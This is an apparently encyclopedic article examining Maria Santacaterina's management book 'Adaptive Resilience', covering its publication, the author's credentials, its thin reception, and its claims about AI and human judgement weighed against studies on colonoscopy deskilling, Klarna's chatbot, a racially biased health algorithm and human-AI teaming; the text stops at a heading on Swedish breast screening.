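# Maria Santacaterina's "Adaptive Resilience" and its treatment of AI and digital change

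## The book, its author and its reception

*Adaptive Resilience: How to Thrive in a Digital Era* is a management book by Maria Santacaterina, a consultant who advises chief executives and boards. Wiley published the 384-page hardback in October 2023. Santacaterina uses the title phrase to mean a capacity to prepare for surprise, adapt and keep growing. She thinks companies must build this capacity deliberately and without giving up human values. Artificial intelligence (AI) takes up a good part of the preface and most of what she has said about the book since. She argues that companies should use AI as a tool and leave judgement to people.

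### Contents and publication

"Adaptive Resilience" has an introduction, nine chapters (Vision, Strategy, Culture, Growth, Innovation, Transformation, Governance, Sustainability and Evolution) and a conclusion. Most chapters are about 25 pages long, and the longest are Evolution at 32 and Governance at 30. The notes start on page 283 and fill about 80 pages, a fifth of the volume, which is a lot for a business book. Their length suggests heavy citation but doesn't show how good the cited work is. Wiley says the book includes "real-life case studies" and is intended for board directors, chief executives and other senior managers.

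Agenda Bookshop's listing for *Adaptive Resilience* gives the publication date as 12 October 2023, while the library record at Rabdan Academy, a college in the United Arab Emirates, gives 2024 and a length of 374 pages. Publishers often print the following year's date in books released in autumn, which would explain the later year.

The preface, which the German bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, appears to be the only part of Santacaterina's text that anyone can read free and in full. The fullest public account of the chapters is a summary by Blinkist, a company that condenses non-fiction books into texts of about fifteen minutes. A blog reposted the whole summary as Lessonist's *Adaptive Resilience* (2024). Four of its five "key ideas" match the chapters on strategy, growth, innovation and transformation. The fifth, on human consciousness and AI, probably draws on the chapter called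 Evolution. Vision, Culture, Governance and Sustainability get no key idea of their own. The omission of Governance matters most because that chapter is the most likely to contain detailed advice on controlling AI.

The condensed version, whose writer is unnamed, also never quotes Santacaterina and describes none of the company case studies that Wiley advertises. The preface presents her claims in her own words, while the condensed version paraphrases them and leaves out the argument and references. The interviews fall between the two, since the programmes' written notes report what she said but in the producers' wording.

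### The moment of writing

Santacaterina signed the preface in London on 6 February 2023. She opens it with the pandemic ("these past three years") and the strain it put on company boards, which faced broken supply chains, worries about staff health and faltering business models, as well as climate change. She presents AI as another pressure on boards and notes that new legislation is about to regulate it further.

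Santacaterina signed the preface on the day Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and less than ten weeks after OpenAI released the rival ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, draft letters and write computer code. The preface mentions neither product, but the finished chapters very probably deal with chatbots and foundation models, the industry's term for large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The condensed version that Lessonist reposted has a passage on both subjects. Agenda Bookshop's subject keywords also include ChatGPT, Bard, OpenAI and "foundation models", although a marketing department could have chosen those.

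Another sign that the book may have changed during production is *Big-picture business transformation guidance with specific, actionable strategies*, a listing at Scorpio Books, a bookshop in Christchurch, New Zealand. It carries what looks like an earlier version of the publisher's description. The listing gives the length as 256 pages and promises a more "equitable, just, and prosperous future" without mentioning technology, whereas Wiley's final text refers to a "digital future" and to steering "new frontier technologies". The book may have grown by half and turned towards AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, or somebody may have written the earlier description before seeing the manuscript. No public source settles which explanation is correct.

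Santacaterina also draws on much older sources. She begins with a maxim about learning something about everything and everything about something, from Thomas Henry Huxley, the Victorian biologist who defended Darwin. From Huxley's 1893 Romanes Lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, she takes the idea that a sense of justice grows out of culture and reflection, and she complains that the automated systems that now run much of daily life show little of it. She closes with Alexander Pope's lines ending "whatever is, is right", an odd choice because the book asks its readers to change nearly everything. The preface openly reflects her training in the humanities.

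### The terms she uses

An algorithm is a set procedure for turning an input into an output. In the preface, Santacaterina describes algorithms as formal logic that settles "binary choices", option A or option B. That description fits older software with hand-written rules better than it fits machine learning, the method behind most present-day AI. In machine learning, programmers do not write out the rules of the task. They let a program adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The resulting model commonly produces a score or a probability, and somebody has to decide what score counts as a yes. Algorithmic decision-making, another term from the preface, means letting such a score, or a fixed rule, settle or largely settle a choice about a person or a business, such as whether an applicant gets a loan.

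Santacaterina writes of "Socio-Technical Systems", which are working arrangements of people, rules and machines whose results depend on all three. In a bank's lending department, for example, software scores the applicant, policy sets the cut-off, and staff may or may not have the authority to make an exception. She also warns of "black box" outcomes, which come from systems where nobody can explain to users or the people affected how the input led to the output.

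She also distrusts the data that such systems learn from. A frequent problem with data is the use of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as when a health programme uses past medical spending to measure medical need. One common safeguard is human oversight, in which a person can check, overrule or stop an automated system. Her main long-term worry about oversight is whether people could stop a system, and she questions whether researchers should keep trying to build "Artificial super intelligence" if people could not then halt it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, met by AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level or better.

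### The author

Nearly everything on record about Santacaterina's career comes from her own publicity or from people with an interest in promoting her. The fullest account is in the notes to her episode of Lasse Rindom's podcast, The Only Constant. According to the notes, she has more than 25 years of experience as a chief executive, senior executive and chief commercial officer for luxury brands and retailers, across more than 100 markets. They list "affiliations" with the lingerie maker La Perla, the London department store Liberty and the wallpaper and fabric house Osborne & Little, as well as with HSBC, several large accounting firms and the magazine publishers Condé Nast and Hearst. The notes do not give her post at each company or how long she held it, so an affiliation could mean anything from running a company to advising it once.

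Speakers Associates' *Maria Santacaterina*, a profile promoting her as a conference speaker, adds that she founded and runs a British board advisory firm called Santacaterina and holds a master's degree in international relations, having earlier studied modern languages, philosophy and political sociology. It also says she spent twenty-five years advising senior leaders through digital transformation programmes. These appear to be the same twenty-five years that Rindom's notes assign to luxury and retail, not an additional twenty-five. The two descriptions may overlap, since retailers went through a great deal of digital change in that time. None of these profiles mentions technical training in computing.

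Her formal connection with AI is a fellowship in ethics and risk at ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. ForHumanity's *Maria Santacaterina* page confirms the title. She evidently wrote the text herself, since it switches to the first person halfway through ("which I call 'adaptive resilience'"). Speakers Associates says she contributed to audit and governance standards there but does not name any.

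In the notes to The Only Constant, Santacaterina is described as one of the year's most influential women in technology according to the British trade magazine Computer Weekly, which overstates the distinction. In 2023 the magazine published a longlist of all the nominees, more than 650 women, from which judges would pick a top 50. Santacaterina is on it as founder and chief executive of her firm, and she is also on the 2024 list of more than 700. The speakers' agency correctly writes "longlist" in its list of highlights but omits the word in the biography underneath.

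Santacaterina is a commercial executive and adviser who was educated in the humanities and later became interested in AI ethics. Her background gives some weight to her advice to directors on running companies, but less to the book's technical claims about what AI can or cannot do, which have to rest on their evidence.

### Reception

No newspaper, trade magazine or academic journal appears to have reviewed *Adaptive Resilience* in the three years since it came out. Searches of the web, news coverage, the preprint server arXiv and the medical database PubMed found no reviews or scholarly works that cite it. The two databases are weak places to look for management research, so the searches could easily have missed a citation in a business journal, though independent press reviews would be harder to miss. They also found no ratings page on Goodreads or Amazon.

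The remaining sources mostly repeat the publisher's description. Crowdsourcing Week's *Adaptive Resilience* entry copies Wiley's blurb word for word, though the label "Editor's note" and the name of the person recommending the book, Epi Ludvik, make it look like a review. ThriftBooks' listing also has the blurb, and no customer ratings. The library record at Rabdan Academy shows two copies, one at Zayed Military University, and no votes from readers.

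Blinkist's *Adaptive Resilience summary* page shows a score of 3.2 from 205 ratings, the largest number of ratings connected with the book. Users were most likely rating the summary, since the score appears next to its 18-minute running time and Blinkist's customers come to read or hear summaries. A middling score for a summary by an unnamed writer is poor evidence about a 384-page book. Some users may simply have disliked the summary's prose, which is full of phrases such as "a delicate dance of technological advancement and fundamental human values".

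Blinkist's promotional copy is less reliable than its digest. One paragraph dates the book to 2023 and another on the same page to 2022, and the paragraph with the wrong year describes *Adaptive Resilience* as a self-help book, with "practical strategies to navigate life's challenges" and stories of individuals who overcame adversity. An introductory line adds "mental toughness", and Blinkist recommends a Gary Chapman title on love languages as further reading. Yet the same page names business leaders looking for digital transformation strategies as the book's readers, which agrees with Wiley. Whoever or whatever wrote the self-help passages seems to have worked from the word "resilience" in the title. The five key ideas are more trustworthy, because they follow Wiley's chapter list and all concern companies.

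BeFreed, a smaller summary service, shows a rating of 3.39 from 18 reviews on its page *Adaptive Resilience by Maria Santacaterina Summary*, but does not state who wrote the reviews or where. It also claims that "global leaders" endorse the book but names none. The page includes three short quotations, among them "Evolve or become obsolete", without page references.

The book received its most substantial attention on podcasts. Besides appearing on Rindom's programme, Santacaterina gave two long interviews in 2024. *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?*, a May episode of Machine Learning Street Talk hosted by Tim Scarfe, ran for well over two hours on a show whose usual guests are AI researchers. *Remembering Human Resilience in the age of A.I. with Maria Santacaterina*, an episode of Love & Philosophy hosted by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Andrea Hiott, lasted more than an hour and a quarter.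 The notes for both episodes link to a shop that sells the book. The invitations suggest that people who follow AI closely thought she was worth interviewing at length, but the interviews are not reviews, and hosts do not usually invite guests in order to judge their books.

The only unfriendly response on record is a customer review on Apple Podcasts by a listener who otherwise likes Machine Learning Street Talk. The reviewer called Santacaterina's episode "awful" and her arguments "paper thin". The reviewer accepted that AI has dangers and was generally glad to hear from people outside the field, but objected that she argued with complete certainty, gave no reasons, and spoke confidently about subjects she did not know. Two remarks particularly annoyed the reviewer, one that people can write without thinking and one that put China's autocracy on a level with Western democracy. Both are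 recorded only in the reviewer's paraphrase. The reviewer also criticised Scarfe for pushing back too feebly.

This is one listener's opinion of one interview, and nothing suggests that the listener had opened the book. Still, the preface gives some support to the listener's point about certainty. Santacaterina states there without qualification that AI "cannot compute nor fully discern" the many dimensions of reality, and she offers no experiment or worked argument for the claim. A preface is not usually the place for one, though, and the 80 pages of notes may well contain what the listener found missing.

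## What the book asks of companies and their leaders

Santacaterina thinks most companies operate on a model that no longer works. The summary in Rabdan Academy's library record, probably in the publisher's words, begins "The present business model is broken" and includes a complaint about "too much talk and very little action". Since one crisis now follows another, she wants boards to prepare for surprises in general, and to build that capability "systematically, consciously and deliberately".

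Santacaterina calls this capability adaptive resilience. In her ForHumanity profile, she describes its purpose as building "enduring value and values" while change accelerates.

### Preparing for surprises nobody can name

Large companies usually keep a risk register, a list of bad events with an estimate of how likely and how costly each one is. A register works well enough for a warehouse fire but badly for events that nobody thought to list. Frigotto, Young and Pinheiro (2022), in *Resilience in Organizations and Societies*, use an old distinction from economics to explain why. Under "risk" the probabilities are known, and under "uncertainty" people can name the possible events but not their odds. Under "ignorance" they cannot even name the events. Santacaterina does not use these terms in the preface, but her argument is strongest as an answer to ignorance, because a company that cannot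 list the next shock needs a general ability to cope.

Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations handle accidents and outages, argues in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) that the capacity to adapt has to exist before a disruption occurs. He adds that plans and automation always leave gaps, because resources are finite and the world changes. Skilled people fill these gaps, often so smoothly that their managers never notice. On this account, a company that replaces those people with automation may look more efficient for years and then fail suddenly. This is probably the best argument for Santacaterina's position, and it comes from research on space shuttle mission control, emergency medicine and web operations.

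### The nine dimensions

Santacaterina divides adaptive resilience into nine dimensions, one for each chapter. The public material covers some in more detail than others. On Vision, she writes in the preface that the world is racing towards an unknown destination, and that strategy stays vague because nobody has a clear picture of the goal. Blinkist's digest presents Strategy as constant adjustment to volatile conditions, with a shift from short-term results to long-term value. It also extends strategy to public health and the natural environment, which most boards would consider outside their responsibility.

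Culture gets less attention. Santacaterina complains that automated systems show little sense of justice, which seems to imply that a company has to decide what it values before its software can reflect those values. For Growth, Wiley promises in its description of the book a "virtuous cycle" that raises profit while the company evolves. Transformation is supposed to happen "from the inside-out and the outside-in", which presumably means that a company changes how it works internally and how it deals with the outside world at the same time.

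Speakers Associates' descriptions of her talks give the most practical account of the remaining dimensions. Companies should handle innovation, ethics and the trust of customers and staff in one programme. Governance means that boards can defend their decisions about AI. Sustainability is "an operating decision, not a communications one". The last dimension, Evolution, extends beyond the company, since the preface ties the new capability to "the survival of our species".

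These headings cover nearly everything a company does, so it is hard to say what adaptive resilience would exclude. The wider literature has the same problem. Frigotto and colleagues quote two critics who asked, "At this rate, what isn't resilience?" The public material also gives no rule for what to do when two dimensions conflict, for example when growth this year would reduce sustainability.

### What leaders should do differently

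Her advice to leaders is easier to act on, because much of it concerns the order of decisions. She wants directors to settle a company's purpose and ethical limits before choosing technology. In the preface she suggests that people might have avoided the worst outcomes of automated systems if they had thought about values "a priori", and she warns that being able to use technology for a task is no reason to use it. If a company buys a system first, it has already paid for it, trained staff on it and perhaps cut the old team by the time someone objects on principle, so acting on the objection is expensive.

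Some evidence suggests that companies do buy AI too quickly. Fortune (2025) reported an IBM survey in which only about one in four AI projects delivered the expected return, and companies expanded even fewer across the whole business. The figures suggest that many boards approved projects without knowing what they would get, though neglect of ethics may have had little to do with the failures.

Santacaterina also wants leaders to combine data with human insight. In Blinkist's paraphrase, data provides the foundation and people add depth from experience and intuition. This is sensible as far as it goes, but intuition is sometimes just habit, and the advice leaves open how to decide when the data and an experienced manager disagree.

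Santacaterina demands that boards understand what they approve. The speakers' agency says that boards "have approved AI strategies they cannot fully explain, govern, or defend." A board can explain what a system is for, what data it learned from, how it tends to fail, who can stop it and what happens to customers when it is wrong. Requiring a literally full explanation would be too strict, because no director can trace how billions of numbers inside a modern model produce one answer, and often its engineers can't either. The looser standard is demanding but reachable, and a board that can't meet it should probably not approve the strategy.

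### Older theories of resilience

Researchers were debating organisational resilience, an organisation's ability to withstand shocks and recover, long before this book. The ecologist C. S. Holling shaped much of the modern idea in 1973. He distinguished stability, how quickly a system returns to its old balance, from resilience, how much disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. Frigotto and colleagues illustrate a similar contrast with a forest, which may grow back after a fire or adjust to a changing climate without becoming a near-desert. Santacaterina is interested in this kind of adjustment, since she doesn't want companies to return to a model she considers broken.

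The economist David Teece is closer to her subject. His theory of dynamic capabilities concerns a firm's ability to sense changes in its market, seize the opportunities and rearrange its people and assets in response. Wiley uses his phrase, promising "strategies for developing dynamic capabilities". Much of the public material on strategy and transformation would fit within Teece's theory.

Santacaterina adds a condition about values, which is that a company that survives by abandoning human values has failed. A cigarette maker could have excellent dynamic capabilities in Teece's sense, and Holling's theory doesn't require a resilient system to be a good one. Her condition also helps explain what should stay the same as a company changes. Frigotto and colleagues argue that resilience requires change but also some continuity of "essence", because a company that changed completely to survive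 would be a different company. Santacaterina asks companies to change nearly everything, and she proposes values as the part to keep.

Woods's work supports Santacaterina's argument less well on governance. He lists initiative among the things that let organisations keep adapting, along with units helping each other at some sacrifice to themselves, direct experience of surprise, and study of the surprises that people handled well. He warns that pressure to follow rules and plans destroys initiative. If a board responded to her call for oversight by adding forms and sign-offs, it could therefore weaken the ability to adapt that she wants. She needs oversight that leaves front-line staff free to depart from the plan, but the public material does not explain how to achieve it.

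### How a board would know it had succeeded

No public source gives a way to measure adaptive resilience. The speakers' agency promises a "working definition" for boards, practical tests of where AI should stop and people take over, and "signals" that a transformation is creating lasting value, but publishes none of them. The book may contain a measure, but neither the publisher nor Blinkist mentions one, and material meant to sell a strategy guide would probably do so. By contrast, Seville's *Resilient Organizations* gives managers a guide for evaluating their own organisation and a section on monitoring its resilience over time.

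Resilience is hard to measure. DesJardine, Bansal and Yang (2019), in *Bouncing Back*, suggest that this may explain why so little research exists on how social and environmental practices contribute to it. For the 2008 financial crisis, they measured how much firms lost and how long they took to recover. Those are good measures, but a board can take them only after a disaster. Before one, it would have to rely on substitutes such as rehearsals, or the time staff need to restore a service after a system fails.

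### Whether values pay

According to the library record, Santacaterina claims that acting on values all people share is the best policy in every part of a business and also raises profits. The record also includes the claim that a business can only excel by creating "a win-win situation".

The opposing view is that values and profit often conflict, and that values matter most when they do. A factory can save money by polluting a river if nobody makes it pay for the damage. A lender can earn well from borrowers who do not understand the terms. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should pursue profit within the law and leave social aims to governments and private citizens. Even if his conclusion is wrong, the conflict is a problem for Santacaterina. A purely selfish company will behave decently anyway when that is profitable, so her advice makes a difference only when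 decency costs money, which is where the promise of higher profit looks weakest.

Her preface also supports this view. She quotes Huxley on how hard it is to bring "the course of evolution" into harmony with the just and the good, and calls this an "elusive goal for millennia". If competition and goodness have been in conflict for that long, they probably still conflict in some parts of business.

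The better evidence concerns the long run. In *The long-term benefits of organizational resilience through sustainable business practices*, Ortiz-de-Mandojana and Bansal (2015) compared 121 matched pairs of US firms over 15 years. One firm in each pair had responsible social and environmental practices and the other did not. The responsible firms had less volatile finances, faster sales growth and a better chance of survival. The researchers found no link between these practices and short-term financial performance.

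The study reasonably supports a weaker claim than Santacaterina's, that decent conduct probably makes a company steadier over a decade or more and may cost it something in the meantime. None of the three long-term outcomes is profit, so the study gives a director whose bonus depends on this year's result no reason to change their mind. Matching also can't remove every difference between firms. Good management may explain both why some companies treat people decently and why they survive, and companies that are already secure can more easily afford good works. The researchers also inferred resilience from the outcomes rather than observing it, so the study shows that responsible firms lasted longer but is less clear about why.

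### Whether automation wears skill away

Santacaterina also argues, in Speakers Associates' summary, that human judgement is "the asset most easily eroded in the rush to automate". The best-known test of that idea comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can flag suspicious spots in the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had regularly used such software performed when they then worked without it.

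The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. It matters to patients because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers. The researchers had expected experience to protect against a decline, and they told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also said that the decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

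The study was not a randomised experiment, though, and the later group contained only patients whose doctors were not using AI that day. If healthier patients ended up in that group, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal change and general trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning to the UK's Science Media Centre when the study came out, and Science Media Centre Spain republished it in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

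There is still little follow-up research, and the October review found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that beginners who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it, but they followed only six doctors. AI may help novices learn what to look for while making experts less attentive, but neither study is strong enough to establish this.

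Any loss also has to be weighed against what AI adds while it is in use. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a 2026 comparison of more than 17,000 colonoscopies, found that doctors detected adenomas in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without. The gain came mainly from very small growths, and AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced ones. Very roughly, if a hospital gained those 2.2 points whenever AI was on and lost the 6 points from the Polish study whenever it was off, it would need to use AI in nearly three-quarters of its procedures for the gains to offset the losses. The two studies involved different doctors and patients, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why the loss matters most where AI is available only some of the time.

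Santacaterina's warning has some support from one careful but non-randomised study of a single visual skill in colonoscopy. That study doesn't show whether directors lose their judgement by relying on AI. A cautious company could still have its staff do some of the work without AI and track how well they do.

### Klarna's chatbot and its return to people

Klarna, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" company, is a less clear example of AI replacement backfiring than is often claimed. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, a 2024 interview, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that a new chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats. He said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected to save $40 million that year. Its need for human agents, who worked for outside contractors, had dropped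 from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000, so it was still using many people even when it was most enthusiastic about AI.

But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that customers would always be able to reach a person and that Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which agents log in and work remotely. Klarna hoped these agents would eventually replace the few thousand it still hired through contractors.

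Klarna kept the chatbot, and its share of the work grew. CXM (2025) reported that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million. In a 2026 podcast interview that Customer Experience Dive reported, Siemiatkowski described AI answering the easy questions and human contact becoming a "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some agents from among its own customers. He admitted there had been "too much focus on cost". He said the company had shrunk from 7,000 employees to 3,000 with the help of AI, and that he expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

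Klarna's accounts for 2026 do not suggest that AI has damaged the company. Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.04 billion, up 27% on a year earlier, and a net profit of $9 million after a loss of $53 million. Customer service and operations costs rose about 14%, from $51 million to $58 million, which was faster than the 8% growth in active customers but much slower than revenue growth. Klarna does not separate spending on people from spending on software in that figure, so the rise can't be attributed to the new agents. The third quarter was weaker. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reported that revenue grew 12% and that Klarna made another net loss, though a smaller one than the year before.

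Klarna's experience partly supports Santacaterina's argument. The company treated customer service mainly as a cost, and its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, concluded that quality had suffered and that customers needed a person to turn to. A board that had decided what it owed its customers before buying the technology might have realised this sooner. But Klarna corrected the mistake without giving up automation, and its reasons were largely commercial. Siemiatkowski spoke of the brand, and compared human service to handmade furniture, which people came to prize once factories made cheap furniture. The agents log in like Uber drivers, and until someone reports what they earn, the arrangement is a weak example of human values in practice. Nearly all the evidence on quality, good and bad, comes from Siemiatkowski.

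Lunar, a Nordic online bank, makes a bolder claim for AI. Its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like AI's manner better than the human kind"), that 80% of customer sessions now end without a human agent stepping in. Of those sessions, 70% get the top satisfaction score in the bank's own surveys, a higher share than when human agents handled every session. The comparison is unfair to the human agents, because their scores included the difficult cases that the AI now passes on. Lunar would need to compare scores on the same kinds of question to show that customers prefer the AI.

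## Whether algorithms should make decisions about people

Santacaterina's preface focuses more on the automated systems that banks, governments and employers use than on customer service chatbots. A wrong result from one of these systems can leave someone without a loan, a job or medical care, while a bad chatbot answer usually wastes a few minutes.

### The argument in the preface

Santacaterina argues that algorithms miss the nuances of human language and of a complicated, changing world because they apply "a narrow set of mathematical rules" to "computable data". The data are also flawed, because organisations collect personal information indiscriminately and find it hard to remove the biases and errors in it. Some systems produce results that nobody can explain, which leaves harm to citizens "unmitigated" and the remaining risks "undisclosed". She adds that morality is too "messy" to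 reduce to mathematical logic.

Santacaterina doesn't quite conclude in the preface that people must make the decisions, but she did in her 2024 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the programme's notes, she also warned that people in healthcare, the justice system and business rely on AI too much, and that systems built on past data can give outdated or wrong answers. A lender whose model was trained on years of low interest rates would probably underestimate defaults after rates rose. Loan officers who trained in the same years could make the same mistake, but an officer who reads the news can adjust within a day, while the model will keep underestimating defaults until somebody notices and retrains it.

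Santacaterina's point about language is outdated, since large language models now handle everyday language fluently. She also moves too quickly from indiscriminate data collection to an "extremely high" potential for harm. Such collection is a privacy problem in itself, but further harm depends on what an organisation does with the data.

### Where human values enter a score

The "binary choices" that Santacaterina attributes to algorithms usually come from the people who set the cut-off for a model's scores. An invented example shows how much the choice of cut-off matters.

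Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for the same loan. A model estimates a 5% risk of default for 600 of them, 15% for 200 and 25% for the other 200, and these estimates are right. The bank earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £5,000 on each default.

| Bank's policy (invented figures) | Loans made | Defaults | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend below 10% risk | 600 | 30 | 320 | £420,000 |
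| Lend below 20% risk | 800 | 60 | 150 | £440,000 |
| Lend to everyone | 1,000 | 110 | 0 | £340,000 |

The model's scores are the same in every row. A bank that cared only about profit would lend up to a risk of one in six, about 17%, because beyond that point the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. In this example it would turn away 150 people who would have repaid. Lending to everyone would help those 150, but it would cost the bank £100,000 and put 50 more customers into default, which can hurt them for years. The scores don't determine how to weigh these outcomes against each other. Somebody at the bank also chose to have the model predict default rather than, say, whether the repayments would leave a family short of money for food.

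Santacaterina is therefore right that mathematics doesn't answer the moral question, but that doesn't mean a person should decide each application. The bank's directors could argue about the cut-off once, publish it and apply it to everybody. A loan officer who decides case by case also has a cut-off, but nobody can see it and it may shift from one day to the next.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

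The best evidence for Santacaterina's worry about data comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling any other patient above the 55th percentile.

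The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

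This case fits much of what Santacaterina describes. The data reflected past inequality, patients lost care because of it, and nobody had told them. The manufacturer learned of the problem from the researchers, then confirmed it in its own records of 3.7 million patients.

The study supports her less on the remedy. Human judgement was already part of the system, because doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

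The patient data are from 2013 to 2015, so these figures describe an old version of the product. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a later version. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer called for developers to run basic audits before a product reaches patients. He also defended AI in medicine, saying that people alone can't manage millions of health variables.

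Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault only because they had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and goal. Most such products are trade secrets, so the system was a black box to outsiders for commercial reasons, even though its central flaw was easy to explain. The researchers also needed to know each patient's race, which complicates Santacaterina's complaint about data collection, because a hospital that recorded less about its patients might never have discovered the bias.

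European lawmakers have since accepted a version of this point. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The change does not require anyone to look for bias, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Formulas against experts

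The opposing case is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after parole, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly every comparison, and later reviews of many more studies mostly found the same. Part of the formulas' advantage is that they always produce the same prediction from the same facts.

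Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a modern version of this argument in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained a model on past cases and estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could have reduced crime without jailing more people, or jailed fewer people without increasing crime. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing judges who differed in leniency. The study was a careful simulation, and no court tried the model on real defendants.

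*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about the faults of human judgement. It defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, as when two judges pass very different sentences for similar crimes. Santacaterina also complains of "noise" in the preface to *Adaptive Resilience*, but she means the clutter in commercial data. *Noise* seriously challenges her position because she tends to compare algorithms at their worst with human judgement at its best.

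A biased formula can harm more patients than a biased doctor, because every hospital that buys it applies the same rule. Formulas also miss facts that nobody thought to include. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Tools in daily use also don't always perform as well as those in research papers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites Kleinberg's work as evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but adds that algorithms in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare have had notably high error rates. He also argues that justice for individuals sometimes requires a person to consider their circumstances, even when predictions are accurate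 on average.

### Whether adding a person helps

Santacaterina recommends roughly a compromise in which software advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

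People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than AI (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the software.

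Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain. Results were better where people and AI took different parts of a task. The researchers warn that this link may not be causal, but it gives companies a reason to try dividing the work before asking staff to check every output.

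*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, even though the model scored higher on its own. Doctors with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These results count against a general rule that a person should make the final decision, at least when accuracy is the aim. They don't address whether a person who loses out gets a hearing, or who is responsible for a mistake. Many people would probably accept a slightly less accurate decision if they got a hearing and someone was responsible for mistakes. A company that also wants accuracy should test its staff, its software and the two together on the same cases before assuming that the combination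 is best.

### Breast screening in Sweden

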